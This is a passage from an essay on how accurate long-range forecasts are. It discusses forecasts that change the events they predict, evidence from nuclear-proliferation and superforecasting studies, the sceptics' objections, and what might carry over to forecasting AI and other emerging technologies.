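Some invented numbers show why this makes scoring hard. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a country will build a weapon if nobody reacts, and that other governments try harder to stop it the higher the published forecast is. If p is the published probability, let the true chance be

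0.6 − 0.5 × p

Suppose a weapon has a 60% chance of being developed if no forecast is published, and publishing a forecast lowers that chance by half the forecast's value. Publishing 60% then lowers the true chance to 30%. The expected Brier score is 0.3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, even though the warning halved the risk. Only a forecast of 40% matches the true chance after publication, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore publish 40%, though one who wants to prevent the weapon might prefer to exaggerate.

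Now suppose the forecast is about whether a rival will start a crash programme, and the rival is more likely to start one if everybody expects it to. Let the true chance be

0.1 + 0.8 × p

A good score is weak evidence of insight when the forecast helps to cause the event. For example, if publishing a forecast of 90% raises the true chance to 82%, and publishing 10% keeps it at 18%, both forecasters will look well calibrated, although they disagree completely and at least one of them has changed the chance of the event.

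Keeping a forecast secret doesn't fully solve this, because the people who read secret forecasts often have the power to act on them. In estimates from 1960 and 1961, American analysts correctly predicted that West Germany wouldn't build its own bomb. But Miller notes in an appendix that they didn't mention their own government's opposition as a reason, and historians think it was an important one.

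### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

The nuclear studies belong to a very small body of evidence. For Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked into how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead have been. He concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises, mainly because so few of the forecasts can be scored properly.

Many past forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are clear enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The real number was about 6.1 billion. Even clear forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so a reader can't tell how confident the forecasters were.

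Accuracy rates for past forecasts also usually lack a baseline, so a forecaster can be right 90% of the time by predicting only obvious things. Muehlhauser found that many forecasting exercises had no plan to check their results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts to fill the gap but advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

Better data exist for shorter periods, mainly from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. The project's best forecasters, called superforecasters, did substantially better than chance a year ahead and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. This suggests that some people's accuracy may decline slowly as they forecast further ahead, but it doesn't show how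 accurate they would be over ten years.

Muehlhauser added a note in March 2023 pointing to the study of the nuclear specialists' forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Tetlock had co-written in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", but those forecasts are evidence that somebody could, at least on one subject.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended their accuracy curves beyond 25 years. By this projection, the nuclear specialists would still beat a coin toss when forecasting a century ahead, while forecasts about borders would be no better than chance after about 50 years. But the curves are based on only three horizons, and a coin toss is easy to beat when most countries never change status.

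### The sceptics' case

Radical sceptics think the success on nuclear weapons was luck. They argue that small, unpredictable events can change the course of history, and that their effects grow with time. With enough groups of experts and enough subjects, they say, somebody will do well by chance. They add that the forecasts covered a fairly calm quarter of a century and that the questions were chosen to suit the forecasters.

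Tetlock and colleagues concede the point about the choice of questions but not the one about luck. They tested whether the specialists' advantage would survive if history had gone differently. It grew slightly when they pretended that Iran had built a bomb, and shrank but didn't disappear when they pretended that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so too. This answers the worry that one lucky outcome explains the advantage. It doesn't show that specialists would do well on other subjects, and the results on borders are a good reason to doubt that they would.

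Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and optimists to design the next test together. Each side would choose some of the questions and say in advance which results would change its mind. For example, a sceptic might bet that expertise has no effect beyond five years. The drawback is the long wait to score forecasts that look 25 years ahead.

Fisher and Severini argue against long-range forecasts of technology. They argue that disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mostly disagreement about how history works. Some people extend an exponential curve, and others expect growth to level off in an S-shaped curve, but both kinds of curve can fit the past well and still give wrong forecasts. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extended an exponential curve from the growth in coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.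 Theodore Modis, a leading advocate of S-shaped curves, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it.

This is a good argument against relying on a single curve, but a weaker one against expecting large changes from AI. Fisher and Severini cite economists who suspect that AI trained on human work can do little more than imitate people, so self-improvement might be an illusion. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress counts against that view. Distrust of long-range forecasts also applies to the forecast that AI will change little.

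### What carries over to technologies that do not exist yet

Tetlock's specialists and the American intelligence agencies were predicting which country would be next to get nuclear weapons, a technology that already existed. They knew roughly what a bomb required and could study the countries that had tried to build one. Someone forecasting who will first have AGI or molecular manufacturing has no earlier possessor to study. The best evidence of forecasting skill therefore comes from predictions of how a technology spreads after someone has it.

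By that standard, solar geoengineering is one of the more promising subjects for long-range forecasting. The method is fairly well understood, so the main question is which governments will choose to use it, and a specialist can ask about means, motives and pressure from other states, much as with nuclear weapons. Quantum computing is harder to forecast because nobody knows which hardware will work, but its builders share a clear goal and publish many of their results. For molecular manufacturing, forecasters don't know how it would be done or who is likely to do it, and expertise may add very little.

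AI falls somewhere between these cases. Forecasters can draw on recent cases of diffusion to predict which companies and countries will match today's leading models within a few years. Predicting who will first build AI that can replace human researchers is more like predicting in 1940 who would build the first atomic bomb. AI companies also keep secrets, as the Manhattan Project did, and people disagree about what counts as AGI, as they did about what counted as having a bomb.

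The mistakes in past nuclear forecasts seem to carry over to AI better than the measured forecasting skill does. An outsider who assumes that a rival needs as many chips as the leader used is repeating the CIA's reasoning of 1947, and will predict too late a date for the next possessor. One who assumes that every country able to build a powerful system will do so is repeating the mistake of 1957, and will list too many possessors. These errors affect different parts of the forecast, so a forecaster who makes both can't expect them to cancel out.

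Some evidence also supports averaging several people's long-range forecasts. In the 1988 and 1997 data, the average forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. The analysts who missed the Soviet bomb mostly shared a false belief about uranium, so an average of their forecasts would also have been wrong.
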